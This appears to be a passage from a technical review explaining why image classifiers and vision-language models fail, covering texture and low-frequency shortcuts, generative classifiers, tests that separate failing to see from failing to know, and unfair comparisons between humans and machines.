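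Networks can use texture as a shortcut because it works on ordinary photographs. BagNet-9, a network that can't detect any pattern larger than 9 by 9 pixels, had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs. When it was trained and tested on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its top-five accuracy was only 10%.

A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape in 81% of its decisions, so the same design can learn to use either shape or texture, depending on the training pictures. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs also improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, including pixelation.

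In their 2020 paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger image collections don't remove opportunities for shortcuts, because most cows stand on grass even in a billion photographs. The 2021 study, with the same first author, found that larger collections brought the biggest gains. Both can be true if extra data make some shortcuts less useful and leave others intact.

The shortcut explanation can be tested. If networks learn their rules from the training pictures, two different designs trained on the same pictures should make more similar errors than two copies of one design trained on different pictures. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues reports evidence of this pattern. It would also help explain why a shadow fitted to one sign classifier often fools another.

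Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the best-known example. They object that a picture with two conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not which one it depends on. The borrowed texture also covered the background, so it took up more area than the shape. They instead weakened one cue at a time. They broke up large shapes by cutting pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and small shapes by using a 6 by 6 grid. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

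| | Large shapes broken up | Small shapes broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on small local shapes, but the treatments were not equally strong. By their own measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces, much as pixelation does between blocks. The columns are therefore hard to compare.

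Comparisons within a column are safer because the people and models were tested on the same pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did when texture was weakened, and more still when small shapes were broken up. Modern training removed much of the difference, and CLIP came close to people in every column, so the older networks' tendency, whatever it is called, isn't a fixed property of image recognition.

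Reliance on texture can explain only some of the failures. A boat's reflection in calm water, for example, has much the same texture and shape as the boat, so a network that relied on shape would also mistake the reflection for a boat.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested networks on tasks in which fine patterns matter most, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each picture into broad and fine waves of light and dark, removed some of them and rebuilt the picture. The networks had based most of their decisions on a few of the broadest waves, although the finer ones were more informative. Removing the broadest waves from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%.

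Şirin and colleagues attribute the broad waves to background features such as shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn. Artificial fog, which mainly changes these waves, lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing the waves recovered up to 40%. Lower image resolution made the networks rely on them more. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ordinary objects, removing the broad waves raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

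Networks may rely on whatever cue is easiest to learn, which in some tasks is overall shading rather than fine texture. That makes the shortcut explanation more general but harder to test, because almost any error could come from some shortcut. A testable version must specify the cue in advance. For example, if a sign classifier relies on broad shading, removing gradual changes in brightness from its images should protect it against soft shadows more than hard ones, because a hard shadow's sharp border also contains fine-scale changes.

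### No model of how scenes produce images

A network can learn to label boats without learning how water reflects them. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argued that human-like intelligence takes more than recognising patterns. In their view, people also build causal models of the world, which they use to explain what they see and to imagine things they can't see.

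The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues connects this idea to training. An ordinary classifier learns discriminatively, which means it can use any feature that separates the labels. It needs no idea of what a realistic example looks like. A generative model learns how likely each picture is for a given label, and can then choose a label with Bayes' rule:

P(label | image) ∝ P(image | label) × P(label)

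The same rule shows how a model of the scene could help with shadows. Suppose 70% of dark patches on brick walls are paint and 30% are shadow, and the bricks stay visible under 95% of the shadows but only 5% of the paint. If the bricks are visible, the probability that the patch is a shadow is 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 89%. An ordinary classifier could learn to make the same inference if its training labels distinguished paint from shadow, but object labels don't.

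Image generation models can also classify images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They added noise to a picture and had the model remove it once for each possible label, with the label as a caption. The label that gave the most accurate result counted as the model's answer. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Google's Imagen followed shape in 99% of its decisions, slightly more than people do.

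An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of noise also classified images by shape much more often. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the noise, which hides fine texture during training, rather than from learning to generate images.

If VLMs lack a model of light and mirrors, systems that have to produce realistic pictures should do better on tests of both. ShadowBench supports this for light, since an image editing model usually drew the missing shadow in roughly the right direction. The evidence on mirrors is weaker and indirect. One VLM was worse at judging collisions when given a depth map, perhaps because it relied on the map's false free space behind the glass.

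The image editor's success is also evidence against the stronger claim that engineers must build physics into the network. Image generation models, like VLMs, learn mostly from pictures and captions, so what they have to produce may matter more than any built-in knowledge. A causal model does not guarantee success either, since people often accept shadows that point the wrong way.

Researchers could give the shadowed traffic sign pictures to a generative classifier and repeat the search for the worst shadow against it. If the search succeeded as often as before, the lack of a scene model would be a poor explanation for that failure. The lack of a scene model explains less about failures under severe pixelation, because knowing how averaging works doesn't bring back the lost detail.

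### Failing to see and failing to know

The same wrong answer can come from missing something in the picture or from not knowing a fact about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate the two in questions such as where the insect in a photograph comes from. They first removed every question that any of their four open VLMs could answer from a blank white picture. They then tested each model in steps:

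1. Ask whether the picture shows the correct species, person or place, and ask the same about three wrong ones. The model must answer "yes" once and "no" three times.
2. If it passes, ask the original question.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the name included in the question.

A model that fails at step 1 hasn't recognised the subject. One that succeeds only at step 3 has the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture, and one that also fails at step 3 seems to lack it. The table shows the range across the four models, in per cent.

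| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognised it, answered only when given the name | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Recognised it, failed even with the name | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

Most errors therefore came after recognition. However, the recognition check is fairly easy, because the question supplies the name and the wrong alternatives are random. A model that can only tell a moth from a beetle might pass it. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can recognise a subject too coarsely to answer the question, in which case a perceptual error would be counted as a lack of knowledge.

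The researchers also blurred, shrank, compressed or added noise to pictures until a model stopped recognising the subject. Small classifiers that used the model's internal image vectors could tell these pictures from pictures of subjects it had never recognised, with a score of 97 out of 100 (guessing gave 31). But only the first group was degraded, so the classifiers could have used a shortcut and scored well just by detecting blur or noise.

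The method would be useful for mirrors and shadows, which the study didn't include. A researcher could ask a VLM whether a chair is real or reflected, then where the real chair stands. If the model answered wrongly, the researcher could describe the mirror and the reflection in words and ask again. A correct answer would then mean that the model has the necessary knowledge but has trouble getting the facts from the picture. The description would give the model more help than the marked mirrors in MIRA-Bench did.

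### Unfair comparisons with people

All these explanations assume that poor test scores reflect a real weakness in the system. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) warned that they can have other causes. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is what it is able to do. A person who fails to read a sign in the dark still knows how to read. Firestone proposed giving people and machines similar constraints, or adapting the task to each.

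If a service shrinks a photograph before the model receives it, comparing the model with a person who views the original reflects the difference in their images as much as the difference in their abilities. The answer format can also affect the comparison. In the texture experiment, people clicked on icons that showed each object's outline, which Burgert and colleagues think may have made them more likely to answer by shape. Their own experiment used written names instead.

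The selection of pictures can also create a difference, as Funke and colleagues showed with minimal images.

Good scores can be misleading in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

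Fairer tests don't always close the gap between people and networks, so unfair conditions can't be its only cause. In a test with written names and identical pictures, people and CLIP each kept 76% of their accuracy when small shapes were broken up, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. The conditions alone therefore can't explain the older network's low score. On ShadowBench, people and models answered the same questions about the same photographs, and the gap was still large.

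Unfair comparisons can make networks look less capable than people, but they can't explain many of the other failures, which are errors regardless of how well people perform. Examples include a classifier reading a speed limit of 25 as 35 and a detector marking a boat's reflection in the water as an obstacle.
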